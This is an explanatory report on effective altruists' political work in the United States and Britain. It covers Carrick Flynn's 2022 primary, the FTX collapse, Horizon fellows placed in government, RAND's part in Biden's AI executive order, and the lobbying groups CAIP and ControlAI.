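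In April the House Majority PAC, which is aligned with the House Democratic leadership, began supporting Flynn. The PAC exists to win seats from Republicans, and nearly every other candidate denounced it for intervening in a contest between Democrats. In the East Oregonian's *Oregon congressional candidate has attracted $6M from national PACs* (2022), one critic asked why it would put its "thumb on the scale" in a crowded field. A spokesman replied that supporting Flynn was a step towards a Democratic majority. Bankman-Fried's $6 million gift to the PAC became public about a week after its first purchase in the race. The timing gave Flynn's rivals an obvious explanation for the PAC's support that neither he nor the PAC could easily rebut, though it doesn't prove a bargain.

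Justice Unites Us said its mission was to support Asian Americans and Pacific Islanders in politics, but its only spending supported Flynn, who is white. It started spending in April, late enough that it did not have to name its donor until after the primary. It then named a health care charity that had never heard of the donation. The group corrected the filing to name Protect Our Future only after Willamette Week asked about it, and called the error a typo.

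Many voters knew Flynn only from television. One resident called him "Mr. Creepy Funds" and another took him for a Russian bot, according to MIT Technology Review's *Inside effective altruism, where the far future counts a lot more*. He had voted in two of the previous 30 elections. A local Democratic organiser who had helped host a candidates' forum wrote in a comment on *Some potential lessons from Carrick’s Congressional bid* that viewers might see three of his ads in an hour and still not know what he had done. His website said he had directed a billion dollars to health programmes, and voters asked her how and with whom. She counted fewer than ten donations to him from Oregonians outside his family, compared with more than 750 to Salinas.

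Salinas was a third-term state representative with a record on health care, the environment and gun safety. The Associated Press reported in *Salinas, Erickson, win primaries in new Oregon 6th District* that Senator Elizabeth Warren, a leader of the party's progressive wing, had endorsed her. BOLD PAC, the political committee of Hispanic House Democrats, spent at least $1 million supporting Salinas, starting nine days after the House Majority PAC first spent money supporting Flynn.

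Between 11 and 14 May, in the last week of the race, Protect Our Future spent $935,705 attacking Salinas. One advertisement called her a drug company lobbyist. A Forum reader found that the source cited for this claim described her as a lobbyist for public employee unions. One of her 11 lobbying clients in 2014 was a pharmacy benefits company, which later gave her campaign $250. The reader concluded that the advertisement was very misleading, and several other effective altruists wrote that they wanted no association with it. None of them had any say over the committee, which never made its reasoning public. But by giving to Flynn and praising him in public, they had associated the movement with his campaign, so the advertisement reflected on them too.

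### What $13 million bought

Salinas won with 26,101 votes (36.8%) to Flynn's 13,052 (18.4%), according to the official *May 17, 2022, Primary Election Abstract of Votes*. Flynn's supporters had expected a much closer result. A poll in early May put Salinas at 18% and Flynn at 14%, with most voters undecided, and the betting site PredictIt had given each roughly even odds.

Flynn's share of the vote was between 17% and 20% in all five counties, while Salinas's ranged from 29% to 48%. One would expect such an even spread from a candidate who reached voters through broadcast advertising and had no local base.

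Outside groups spent about $1,000 for each vote Flynn received. The money probably had an effect, since Flynn, a newcomer, finished ahead of a former county commissioner and a sitting state representative. But its returns fell quickly. Cody Reynolds, an army veteran who largely paid for his own campaign, raised $2.7 million and won 11.2%. Flynn had about five times as much money supporting him and won about 1.6 times as many votes. According to a comment on the academic research quoted in *Early spending research and Carrick Flynn*, political scientists doubt that donations change many results but see somewhat more effect for little-known candidates.

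### The lessons effective altruists drew

*Some potential lessons from Carrick’s Congressional bid*, written as the votes came in, argued that most of Flynn's handicaps were avoidable: he had no local allies, little practice at talking like a politician, a poor voting record and only two recent years in the state. The author thought a candidate who had held local office first would probably have won, and guessed that more than 30% of American effective altruists would have at least a 20% chance of reaching Congress if they devoted themselves to a community and practised. One second-place finish is thin evidence for that guess. Most people who spend years in local politics never reach Congress, and few effective altruists have shown any wish to try.

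Bankman-Fried's other candidates provide better evidence. Nearly all had held office, and several received $1 million to $2 million. Their opponents also called them tools of the cryptocurrency industry, but the charge did little damage. Three of them, Lucy McBath in Georgia, Robert Garcia in California and Valerie Foushee in North Carolina, won their primaries. These results fit the view that voters forgive outside money when they already know the candidate. Another possible explanation is that Protect Our Future mostly picked people who were likely to win anyway, such as McBath, who was already in Congress.

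The political journalist Matthew Yglesias put more weight on bad luck. He argued in the comments that Salinas was the only Hispanic Democrat with a realistic chance of joining the House that year, which gave BOLD PAC a reason to match Flynn's money that it would not have had in another district. A reader replied that BOLD PAC acted only after the House Majority PAC tried to defeat a Latina front-runner, and doubted that a late purchase worth about a tenth of the outside spending could explain a two-to-one defeat. The dates support the reader. If Flynn's backers provoked the spending against him, a future candidate with the same kind of backing should expect the same response.

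The local organiser, who had worked as a lobbyist and on campaigns, thought effective altruists would have done more for pandemic preparedness by spending the same money on approaching Salinas. She said that new legislators rarely achieve much, but a committee chair who trusts an adviser can change what gets a hearing.

Flynn's opponents attacked him over cryptocurrency, inexperience and outside money, but not over effective altruism. His veganism, his work abroad and his writing on superintelligence never became issues. His supporters took some comfort in this and inferred that EA ties were no great handicap for a candidate. But his opponents may have ignored those ties only because they had easier targets.

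One of the donors, jefftk, mainly learned to find out early whether voters like a candidate and to treat a previous local election win as good evidence that they do. He applied this lesson four years later when he gave to the New York legislator Alex Bores.

### The case against seeking office

In July 2022 a Forum user called iamasockpuppet published a broader objection, *EA Shouldn’t Try to Exercise Direct Political Power*. The post first disputed the estimate of what Flynn could have achieved. Forecasters at the time gave Republicans an 87% chance of winning the House, where the minority party has almost no power. Democrats already held the House and had not passed their own president's plan, most likely because of the Senate filibuster, which a House member cannot affect. Only 14 of the 101 new representatives in the previous Congress had been the main sponsor of a bill that passed. House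 leaders decide most of what reaches the floor, and in 2017–18 they brought no bills there under rules that let any member offer amendments. Republicans won the House that November, so Flynn would have begun in the minority.

The post's second argument was that running candidates would make enemies for effective altruism, which had no organised opposition in 2022. Anyone running against an EA candidate would have a reason to pay researchers to discredit the movement, and since nearly all EA candidates would be Democrats, many of those opponents would be fellow Democrats in primaries. A commenter added that if Warren and other progressives turned against EA, its student groups would struggle at the universities where it finds most of its recruits. The author preferred that effective altruists try to influence politicians already in office, and praised Guarding Against Pandemics for endorsing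 five incumbent Republicans as well as Democrats.

Several readers objected that the post confused a movement seeking power with individuals running for office. They argued that an effective altruist could serve as an ordinary party politician and press the movement's causes on the rare occasions they came up. The author answered that the national press had treated Flynn as the movement's candidate, and that a member of Congress has to vote on everything and so joins one coalition or the other.

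Other readers thought the post gave too little weight to how a member's influence grows over time. Seniority brings power in the House, and incumbents usually keep their seats, so a member who achieves nothing in a first term may chair a committee 15 years later. This is a good response to statistics about new members, but it is less relevant to AI if the important decisions come within a few years.

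The sharpest exchange concerned spending on local projects, which members of Congress regularly insert into large bills. One reader argued that a member devoted to passing the movement's legislation could do the same, and that Flynn, in a narrowly divided House, could have refused to vote for bills without money for AI safety. The author replied that local projects showed the opposite, since the groups that benefit from them almost never hold office. Both were partly right, because groups can get money by lobbying but need a legislator who wants to deliver it. Voters in a district also notice a new bridge far more readily than a disaster that never happened.

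### The collapse of FTX

In May 2022 Bankman-Fried said he might spend $1 billion on the 2024 elections. On 11 November FTX filed for bankruptcy, after customers tried to withdraw their deposits and found the exchange did not have them. Bankman-Fried's trading firm, Alameda Research, had been using the money. In November 2023 a jury convicted him of fraud and conspiracy, and in March 2024 a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison.

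In public records, Bankman-Fried's donations had gone mainly to Democrats, with a few to Republican senators. After the bankruptcy he told an interviewer that he had given about the same amount to each party, and had hidden the Republican share because he expected journalists to react badly. Prosecutors described a scheme in which executives gave company money under their own names. Singh gave mainly to Democrats and liberal causes, while another executive, Ryan Salame, gave mainly to Republicans. Both pleaded guilty to campaign finance offences. Prosecutors said that customers' deposits had paid for more than $100 million in political contributions before the 2022 midterms. They dropped the campaign finance charge against Bankman-Fried because the Bahamas had not agreed to extradite him on it.

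Some of the money behind Flynn may therefore have belonged to FTX's customers. Nobody has suggested that Flynn or his volunteers knew this. Flynn lost when most people still thought Bankman-Fried was an honest billionaire, so Bankman-Fried's crimes cannot explain the result. The Oregon race is still evidence about how unknown candidates with one very rich backer fare.

The fraud exposed the movement's dependence on a single donor and harmed its quieter work as much as its election spending. Guarding Against Pandemics had worked with both parties and lobbied for funding that few people opposed, much as critics of the Flynn campaign had recommended. It lost its main source of funds, and Gabriel Bankman-Fried stepped down. The FTX Future Fund, which made longtermist grants for Sam Bankman-Fried, had made 262 grants and investments by June 2022, according to MIT Technology Review. Its whole staff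 resigned just before the bankruptcy and warned that they would probably be unable to honour many of the grants they had promised. Groups that had already received money faced claims from the bankruptcy estate, which also wrote to politicians asking for their donations back. Effective Ventures, the charity that then housed both the Centre for Effective Altruism and 80,000 Hours, agreed to pay the estate about $27 million, equal to everything it had received from FTX in 2022. After the crisis, the movement relied more than before on Moskovitz and Tuna.

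Before FTX collapsed, Bankman-Fried was the best-known example of "earning to give", which means taking a well-paid job to donate the proceeds. After he was convicted of fraud, critics of effective altruism could point out that he had explained his career in the movement's terms.

The general public hardly noticed the connection between FTX and effective altruism. Early in 2022 the research group Rethink Priorities estimated that about 7% of American adults had heard of effective altruism on a generous reading of their answers, and under 3% on a strict one. Its surveys after the collapse again found low awareness, and few of those who knew of the movement mentioned FTX unprompted. Among effective altruists, however, average satisfaction with the community fell by between half a point and one point on a ten-point scale, and about half of those surveyed said the crisis had given them concerns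 about the community, its organisations or its leaders.

National samples of this kind contain almost no congressional staff, political reporters or large donors. Those groups had followed the FTX story closely, and the movement's access to government depended on their opinion far more than on the public's.

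## Placing staff in government: the Horizon fellowships and their critics

In the year Flynn lost, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) also began paying for technology experts to work in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. It set aside nearly $3 million for the first group. The programme became the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a Washington nonprofit that takes no positions on policy and places fellows with both parties. This quiet, bipartisan approach did not protect it from political attack, and by the summer of 2024 a senior Republican senator was investigating who paid its fellows.

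### How the fellowship works

Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's co-founder and director, got the idea for the fellowships while recruiting for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. Zwetsloot told The Chronicle of Philanthropy, in *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023), that applicants who understood the technology had no policy experience, which made them risky to hire, and that it was often easier to hire policy people and teach them some AI. Zwetsloot had never run a nonprofit, so Open Philanthropy housed the project for its first cycle.

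Horizon asks applicants for knowledge of a technology such as AI or biotechnology, and doesn't require a policy background. Past fellows include engineers, lawyers, doctors and historians. Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) gives the terms for the 2027 cohort:

| Level | Typical experience | Base salary | First term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junior fellow | Under 3 years, no PhD | $78,000 | 6 months, think tanks only |
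| Fellow | 3 years or more, or a PhD | $130,000 | 12 months |
| Senior fellow (new) | 12 years or more | $190,000 or more | 12 months |

Horizon asks candidates written questions, interviews them, gives them a short paid work test and checks their references. It makes most offers by the end of November. From January to March, the new fellows train remotely and part-time, learning how the federal government works and how to write memos for officials. They then meet policy experts over a weekend in Washington.

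Matching happens in April and May. Fellows choose which offices to approach, and Horizon makes introductions and helps them prepare for interviews. Nearly all find a placement, and most get several offers. Horizon starts paying them when the placement begins, usually in the summer, but the host directs their work. Some stay for a second term or move to a different host.

The 2025 cohort had 27 fellows, the largest up to then, according to Longterm Wiki's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*. More than 100 people are current or former fellows, and Horizon reports that over 90% of its alumni took full-time jobs in policy or government. Many of them might have found such jobs anyway, since Horizon selects people who want that career. Still, fellows interviewed for Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, an assessment for donors, felt the programme had made a real difference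 to their decision to enter public service.

### Who pays, and what the rules cover

Tax filings for 2022–2024 show $30.1 million in grants to Horizon from 11 funders, according to Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*. Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna, gave $11.8 million (39%). Another $14 million came through the National Philanthropic Trust and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which pass on money for individual donors without naming them in these filings. The couple's share could be higher, so outsiders cannot tell how far Horizon has diversified its funding. Its other supporters include the Lonsdale Family Philanthropic Fund and the Maurice Amado Foundation.

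Horizon says that, under its conflict-of-interest rule, it refuses money from donors who want the fellowship to bring about a particular policy. It also says it does not teach fellows policy positions or steer them to particular offices.

The main law for placing outside staff in federal agencies is the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970, which lets universities and nonprofits lend employees to the government and keep paying them. People on loan are subject to the criminal conflict-of-interest law, which bars officials from working on matters that affect their own finances or their employer's. The conflict-of-interest law does not cover donors who fund the employer and have views on the policy. Agencies do not have to report these loans to the government's central personnel office, so nobody has a full list.

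Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, told Politico that congressional fellows should not work on issues in which their funder has a policy interest. That rule would largely keep AI experts paid by Horizon from working on AI, and doctors paid by a health foundation from working on health. David Skaggs, a former Democratic congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, asked for full disclosure of where fellows come from. Disclosure would restrict Horizon much less. Horizon already listed its fellows on its website, but the site gave little information about the network that its first funder was paying for.

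### Politico's investigation

*How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (Bordelon 2023), published in Politico on 13 October, described that network. Horizon fellows worked on AI or biosecurity for all three of Senate majority leader Chuck Schumer's main lieutenants on AI legislation, the Democrat Martin Heinrich and the Republicans Mike Rounds and Todd Young. Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat who was planning a licensing scheme for advanced AI with the Republican Josh Hawley, had a fellow who had come straight from OpenAI. Other current and former fellows worked at the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State, for the House Science and Senate Commerce committees, and at think tanks including CSET and the RAND Corporation.

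Nobody disputed the placements, but the fellows' effect on legislation was much harder to establish. Open Philanthropy wrote on its website that fellows would help draft bills and brief members, and photographs showed two of them inside a closed Senate forum on AI. Young's office said its fellow worked mostly on biotechnology. The Senate Commerce Committee's fellow had worked largely on a law about semiconductors and science funding, and the committee had since hired that person full-time. Blumenthal's office would not say whether its fellow was working on licensing. Bordelon did not trace any clause of a bill to a fellow. Offices that already care about AI are the most likely to want an AI expert, so a fellow's presence does not show that the fellow created the interest.

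Critics of the network argued that it was steering Congress towards distant dangers. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, feared that lawmakers would neglect bias, misinformation, copyright and privacy. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a Brown University computer scientist who had co-written the Biden White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, thought Congress would spend time on AI only once, so attention to one kind of risk would take away from the other. RAND's spokesperson, Jeffrey Hiday, replied that analysts could discuss both at once.

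Zwetsloot said that the fellows held varied views on existential risk and that Horizon did not screen for belief in it. But an Open Philanthropy document from August 2022, early in the program, said the fellowship would consider candidates who shared the funder's interest in global catastrophic risks, though it also said that it valued ideological diversity and expected no particular worldview. That wording no longer appeared on Horizon's page about the fellowship when Politico checked.

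A second charge, made by Raji, was that a licensing regime would entrench OpenAI and Anthropic because only a few companies could cope with it. Open Philanthropy had close ties to both, and one of its senior officers, Luke Muehlhauser, sat on Anthropic's board. Open Philanthropy's spokesperson, Mike Levine, answered that rules for the most powerful models would burden rich companies and leave small developers alone. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had urged Congress to license advanced AI, but the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark opposed licensing because it looked like "picking winners". Asked about motives in *The billionaire bucks shaping AI policy* (Schreckinger, 2023), Bordelon said that even the critics thought most effective altruists were sincere.

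Funders can influence a debate without giving anyone orders. CSET received almost all of its funding from Open Philanthropy, with $55 million before its 2019 launch and $42 million more in 2021. Bordelon told Schreckinger that experts who doubted the focus on existential risk had become reluctant to say so on the record. In Politico's later feature *DC vs. Silicon Valley*, the biosecurity researcher Nancy Connell said that superiors at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security had pressed staff to describe problems as catastrophic to win Open Philanthropy grants. The centre replied that its work on large-scale biological threats long predated the first such grant. Other researchers in the feature spoke anonymously because they feared losing EA-linked funding. Their fear is some evidence of the pressure they described, but the rest of what they said is hard to check because they are anonymous.

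Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat active on AI, told Politico that advocates often raised existential threats with him, while very few asked him to regulate biased facial recognition. He was still unsure that the existential threats were real. Samuel Hammond, an economist at the Foundation for American Innovation and an ally of the movement, thought effective altruists deserved credit for building expertise on AI years before Washington paid attention.

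### RAND and Biden's executive order

The evidence of influence is stronger for RAND, which has advised the US government since the 1940s. Its chief executive, Jason Matheny, had founded CSET and then held senior technology posts in the Biden White House until June 2022. Jeff Alstott, a senior RAND scientist, had worked with him at the White House. Open Philanthropy gave RAND $5.5 million for research on AI risk in April 2023 and $10 million for biosecurity in May. Matheny could decide how to spend the money, but Open Philanthropy knew what he thought was important.

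That April, Alstott emailed a detailed plan for licensing advanced AI to members of the Omidyar Network, a group of policy organisations, and said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff from both parties. He said it was not a RAND report and asked the recipients to keep it off the public internet. RAND told Bordelon that the document was not yet final. The email shows a senior figure in the network privately promoting a specific policy to Congress, which has not enacted licensing. Nothing in the reporting shows a Horizon fellow doing the same.

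President Biden signed his executive order on AI on 30 October 2023. Section 4 required companies developing the most powerful models to tell the government about their training and safety tests, and required owners of very large computing clusters to report them. In December, Politico reported that RAND staff had helped write the order. According to Best of AI, a news digest, Politico based this on an AI researcher's account and a recording of an internal RAND meeting. In the recording, employees also worried that Open Philanthropy's money was damaging RAND's reputation for objectivity.

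That October, Matheny had told staff that RAND's analyses had "informed new export controls and a key executive action", according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. Hiday did not deny that RAND had contributed, and said it exists to do research and share its expertise with policymakers, according to DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden’s Executive Order* (2023). A RAND spokesperson later told Fox News that Matheny had "no role" in crafting the order. RAND could have contributed without Matheny having a role if its researchers supplied text and he did not.

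The remaining dispute is over who had the ideas. Liberty Nation quoted the researcher who spoke to Politico as saying that RAND had been the first to recommend key provisions, and that this made it an "influence operation" and no longer a source of technical help. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, the senior Republican on the Commerce Committee, later pointed out that the order contained all six recommendations from Alstott's Senate testimony. But Alstott testified only six weeks before Biden signed the order, when he may already have known what the White House was planning. There is good evidence that RAND helped draft the order. Nobody has produced evidence that Open Philanthropy asked for the provisions, although they matched its priorities.

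The order also gave RAND a chance at government money, which drew the first formal objection from Congress. *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank*, another Politico report, describes a letter of 14 December 2023 from six members of the House Science Committee, including its Republican chair, Frank Lucas, and its senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren. They had learned that the National Institute of Standards and Technology planned to give AI safety research grants to two outside groups without open competition. Two people with knowledge of the plan said one of the groups was RAND. The complaint at this stage was about scientific standards, and the letter's footnotes listed a RAND study of AI and biological weapons as an example of work that had not gone through peer review. The agency said it had made no decision and was exploring a competitive process.

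### Older fellowships and a British parallel

Zwetsloot and Levine defended Horizon by pointing to older programmes. The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) pays for fellows in Congress. TechCongress, founded by former House staffer Travis Moore, had placed 140 technology experts in congressional offices by early 2026 and was adding 16 more, according to Roll Call's *Trading startups for statutes* (2026). Moore copied the idea from a programme that brings medical professionals to Capitol Hill with money from the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation. The foundation's wealth came from the health company Johnson & Johnson. About two-thirds of TechCongress's alumni moved into public service or nonprofits. Horizon has given $240,000 to TechCongress and $150,000 to the AAAS, according to Impala's *HORIZON INSTITUTE FOR PUBLIC SERVICE*.

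Venkatasubramanian preferred to compare Horizon with Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive and an investor in AI. *Playing Both Sides* (Winters, 2022) describes how Schmidt's philanthropy indirectly paid people in the White House science office under Biden. That office was then working on discrimination by algorithms, one of the present-day harms that Horizon's critics wanted Congress to put first. Private funding of government staff is thus an old practice that people with quite different priorities have used.

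Horizon's case differs in how much one couple funded. Moskovitz and Tuna paid for the fellowship and several of the think tanks where fellows worked, and Moskovitz had also invested in a company that the resulting laws would regulate. Even an entirely independent fellow could hear much the same view of AI from most of the experts available to them.

In the same 2023 article, Bordelon wrote that researchers affiliated with effective altruism and focused on long-term risks "largely dominate" British efforts to regulate advanced AI, but named none of them and gave no example of a decision they had changed. That year Britain had recruited researchers into a new Frontier AI Taskforce, which soon became the government's AI Safety Institute. Ministers had chosen to make catastrophic risk a priority, so the presence of researchers who worried about it may have been as much a result of the policy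 as a cause.

### Republican scrutiny and the change of administration

Cruz made the complaint partisan. In July 2024 he wrote to the Commerce Department, the Federal Trade Commission, the National Science Foundation and the Transportation Department (Senate Commerce Committee, *Sen. Cruz Opens Investigation into Big Tech Funding Salaries*). The White House had said that agencies completed every task due within 180 days of Biden's order while hiring only 150 people for AI roles. Cruz suspected that staff on loan had done the rest of the work. His letter to Commerce (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024) cited Politico's first article and a New York Post report that Moskovitz was paying fellows at the National Security Council and two departments. He concluded from these that large AI companies were shaping policy from inside the government.

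The conclusion goes well beyond the evidence. Moskovitz is an investor and donor, and Cruz did not show that an AI company had paid these fellows. Cruz went further in his September 2024 letter to RAND, also on the Senate Commerce Committee's website. He called Open Philanthropy the "charitable arm" of the AI companies and tied RAND's work on the order to an alleged campaign to censor conservatives. He accused the network of helping Democrats police speech, whereas critics on the left in Politico's reporting had accused it of ignoring racial bias and misinformation.

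Matheny brought Ben Buchanan from CSET into the Biden White House on one such loan, and Buchanan helped design limits on chip exports to China. Georgetown University kept paying his salary, and the government reimbursed the university every month, according to records obtained by the Washington Examiner for *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026). Buchanan said he had followed all the ethics rules and answered only to Biden and senior White House staff, and that President Trump had used the same law to hire AI experts. The newspaper acknowledged that donors often support people who already agree with them, so a shared funder does not prove that the funder dictated anyone's opinions.

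The network's largest policy success ended with the change of president. On 23 January 2025, three days after taking office, Trump told officials to end the Biden administration's measures regulating advanced AI, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*. The reporting rules in section 4 had lasted less than 15 months. A RAND paper had warned in April 2024 that a new president could overturn the order and had advised Congress to consider legislation. Experts with good access could get text into an executive order within months, but a statute would have needed votes from both parties. Most of Biden's senior AI officials left for universities and think tanks, and some went to AI companies, according to Pirate Wires, a technology publication.

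Horizon fared much better. By the Washington Examiner's count, it had placed nine fellows with Republicans in Congress and six with Democrats by November 2025. The conservative Heritage Foundation had also taken fellows. One fellow worked for Senator Jim Banks of Indiana, who introduced a bill in August 2025 to give American buyers priority over foreign ones for the most advanced chips. Many effective altruists favour such controls, as do Republicans who worry about China. Banks's office did not answer when the newspaper asked whether the fellow had helped with the bill. A person close to Horizon said some fellows were sceptical of effective altruism, and several had published essays against its more apocalyptic arguments.

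Horizon's alumni have since taken jobs at the State Department and the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. In 2026, while White House officials attacked effective altruism by name, Horizon opened an AI Rapid Response Fellowship to place experienced professionals in executive branch offices as soon as possible.

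## Lobbying openly about extinction: the Center for AI Policy and ControlAI

Horizon takes no position on any bill, but two other groups told legislators plainly that AI could kill everyone and asked for laws to prevent it. Neither has yet changed a law. The Center for AI Policy (CAIP), in Washington, held 406 meetings with Congress in under two years, then ran out of money in 2025 and stopped work. ControlAI, in London, had persuaded 125 British legislators by May 2026 to sign a statement on the danger, and a Labour MP has since introduced ControlAI's bill to ban superintelligence.

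### The Center for AI Policy's bill and its meetings

Four volunteers with no political experience launched CAIP in June 2023. Jason Green-Lowe, a product safety lawyer and long-standing effective altruist, joined to write its legislation and became executive director. Much of the founding team quit soon after CAIP made its first professional hires that winter, and it did not reach its full staff of ten until January 2025. Its lobbyists included former aides to a Republican and a Democratic House member. As a 501(c)(4), it could lobby for particular bills without limit.

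Green-Lowe chose Congress because its decisions last. A new president can cancel an executive order, as Trump had just done with Biden's, and the federal government can override a state law, but Congress rarely repeals its own statutes. In April 2024 CAIP published a model bill, the Responsible AI Act. Private auditors would have to examine the most advanced AI systems, and a small federal office would check the audits and could block a system's release if they did not satisfy it. A revised version in April 2025 relied more on the auditors and less on officials, to appeal to Republicans. The bill also contained:

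- joint liability for developers and others who contribute to a catastrophe, with a right to sue for groups that suffer at least $1 billion in damage
- security rules and customer checks for the largest data centres, and reports from wholesalers that sell 100 or more specialised AI chips in a quarter
- emergency powers to act against a system that is causing a catastrophe or escaping human control.

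CAIP did not ask for a pause in AI development. Green-Lowe thought a global moratorium would probably protect people better than audits, but found that congressional staff met any talk of one with "blank stares and a rapid end to the meeting". They invited him back when he talked about audits. He also wanted the data-centre rules because a government that later decided on a pause would need to know who owned the chips.

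Besides its 406 meetings, CAIP had held 20 events and received 46 press mentions by May 2025. Green-Lowe said the offices of three senior members had accepted CAIP's edits to their AI bills, but would not name them. None of the three bills passed. CAIP endorsed about a dozen other bills and was the only listed supporter of the Nucleic Acid Screening Act, which would have spent $5 million on checking the customers of laboratories that sell synthetic DNA. It also endorsed two candidates for Congress. One, the New Jersey Republican Tom Kean Jr., later questioned AI company chiefs in a letter that echoed CAIP's candidate survey.

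Outsiders cannot check the edits, and the number of meetings measures effort rather than results. After the closure, a former colleague of Green-Lowe's who thought the work was worthwhile wrote that nobody really knew how much difference it had made.

### Why the money stopped

In 2024 several donors gave CAIP six-figure sums after a half-hour video call. In 2025 its income fell by more than half. When Green-Lowe asked readers of the EA Forum for donations that May, CAIP needed about $1.6 million a year and had $150,000 left. He had already asked Open Philanthropy, Longview, Macroscopic, the Long-Term Future Fund, Manifund, MIRI and two individual donors, without success. In June CAIP could no longer pay anyone and stopped operating.

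Green-Lowe published the rejections. Open Philanthropy praised CAIP's policy thinking but said the group would not add enough to clear an "especially high bar" for 501(c)(4) organisations, for which donors are scarce. It doubted CAIP's "political aptitudes" and found its lobbying record better than expected but still too weak. Longview called the work good but said it had more promising things to fund. A manager at the Long-Term Future Fund worried that CAIP blurred the dangers of unreliable AI with those of AI that deceives and exterminates people, and that it might give up honesty to gain influence. CAIP did hold panels on subjects such as AI and music to meet new staffers, but Green-Lowe could point to recent articles in which it had openly stated its fear of extinction.

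His former colleague first blamed the funders' dislike of advocacy, then gave more weight to CAIP's own mistakes after talking to people who knew the funding world. They thought it had hired too fast and put people in jobs that did not suit them. Staff also disagreed about strategy, and two founding members left early. None of these critics thought CAIP had done more harm than good.

Readers offered less flattering explanations for the refusals. One said that press coverage, such as Politico's, had made federal policy work risky for prominent donors. Another suspected that funders with money or friends in AI companies would avoid groups that might slow those companies down, but was not confident that this had hurt CAIP. Jaan Tallinn is a counterexample, since he invested early in Anthropic and still helped fund CAIP.

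### Researchers, advocates and the people who fund them

Green-Lowe turned his appeal into seven posts, *An Activist View of AI Governance*, arguing that the movement funds far too much research and far too little advocacy. He counted staff at organisations working on American AI policy, mostly from their websites, and found the equivalent of 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 full-time advocates, or 3.6 to one. He left out CAIP's ten staff because they were about to lose their jobs. Counting all ten as advocates would lower the ratio to about 3.1 to one.

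The count covers only staff. For money, his former colleague's best guess was that advocacy received about $20 million of the roughly $800 million spent on AI safety each year, or 2.5%, with a plausible range of 1% to 15%. This estimate is much less certain than the staff count because many grants are private. The two figures also have different bases, because the $800 million includes technical research.

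Green-Lowe argued against the ratio with an analogy to building. A surveyor is very useful to a crew of 1,000, because better planning makes every carpenter more productive. With only one carpenter, a second carpenter adds more than any number of surveyors. In his view, researchers help only by making advocates more persuasive, so they should be the smaller group. He listed eleven policy ideas that researchers had proposed, often years earlier, but that nobody had drafted in detail or taken to a legislator.

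The analogy holds only if research reaches government solely through advocates. But RAND's researchers helped to draft Biden's executive order. Green-Lowe's count also excluded government employees, so it leaves out every Horizon fellow working in a federal agency or for Congress. Still, Biden's order did not outlast his presidency. A lasting law would need votes in Congress, where Green-Lowe found that offices lacked very basic knowledge. In December 2024, at least five offices were surprised to learn that existing whistleblower laws did not cover AI developers' employees.

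He blamed the imbalance on the people who choose the grants. From public biographies of staff at five large AI safety funders, he identified one person with definite experience of political advocacy, five borderline cases and ten people with a little. Weighting staff by experience, he counted the equivalent of five advocates and 19 researchers. He argued that researchers understand and like research, and so fund it. He also found no funder that scored applications against a published list of criteria, as he had done for five years when judging grants for homelessness services. Without published criteria, he said, applicants cannot know what is expected and grantmakers cannot catch their own biases.

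The head of another nonprofit defended Open Philanthropy, saying that its relevant teams had only about ten people, who constantly consulted experts at places such as CSET and RAND, and that hiring a political veteran onto so small a team would be extremely demanding. Green-Lowe answered that most people at those think tanks study policy and have never had to win a vote. One grantmaker feared that advocates judged on published targets would chase the targets, for instance by booking hundreds of pointless meetings. Green-Lowe proposed also scoring the quality of meetings, which would require someone able to judge it.

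His evidence of bias is suggestive at best. He set the cut-offs and weights himself, and tax law would favour research no matter who chose the grants. Donors get no tax deduction for giving to a 501(c)(4), and many foundations and donor-advised funds cannot give to one at all. Advocacy can also backfire by making AI a party issue, whereas a poor research paper mostly wastes money. Still, the funders seem to have accepted part of the criticism. Open Philanthropy hired a political expert in April 2025, shortly after turning CAIP down, and Longview advertised for an AI policy specialist in June.

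Not all of Open Philanthropy's staff objected to blunt warnings. In *lukeprog's Quick takes*, Luke Muehlhauser wrote that people who expect superintelligence to kill everyone should argue it "loudly and repeatedly", because lack of political will was the greatest barrier to reducing the risk, though he added that public argument has limits. A later essay, *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, repeats the ratio of 3.6 to one and reports that only one of 1,534 written submissions to a United Nations dialogue on AI mentioned "takeover".

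### How ControlAI recruits legislators

ControlAI grew out of Conjecture, a London AI company, in 2023, according to Longterm Wiki, which found no disclosure of ControlAI's major funders. Andrea Miotti founded ControlAI and is its chief executive. It is a nonprofit company in Britain and a 501(c)(4) in the United States, according to its *About Us* page.

In *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* (2026), Miotti argues that countries will commit money, attention and diplomatic leverage to an international ban on superintelligence only if their leaders understand that the alternative may be extinction. Most leaders have never heard the argument, so ControlAI explains it to them "without mincing words" and asks them to act. The report doesn't mention effective altruism, but ControlAI's strategy is the opposite of the movement's habit of quiet influence. A reader of Green-Lowe's appeal objected to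 that habit, arguing that if lobbyists hide their views to gain access, nobody will listen when they finally state them.

ControlAI began writing to British legislators in December 2024, when it had no contacts in Parliament. About three full-time staff do the work. They ask for a meeting, explain the risk, invite the legislator to sign a statement, and then encourage signatories to speak publicly and take action in Parliament. The most detailed account of the results is *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, by lgonza and a co-author. Both belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that some ControlAI staff helped found, and they let ControlAI comment on a draft.

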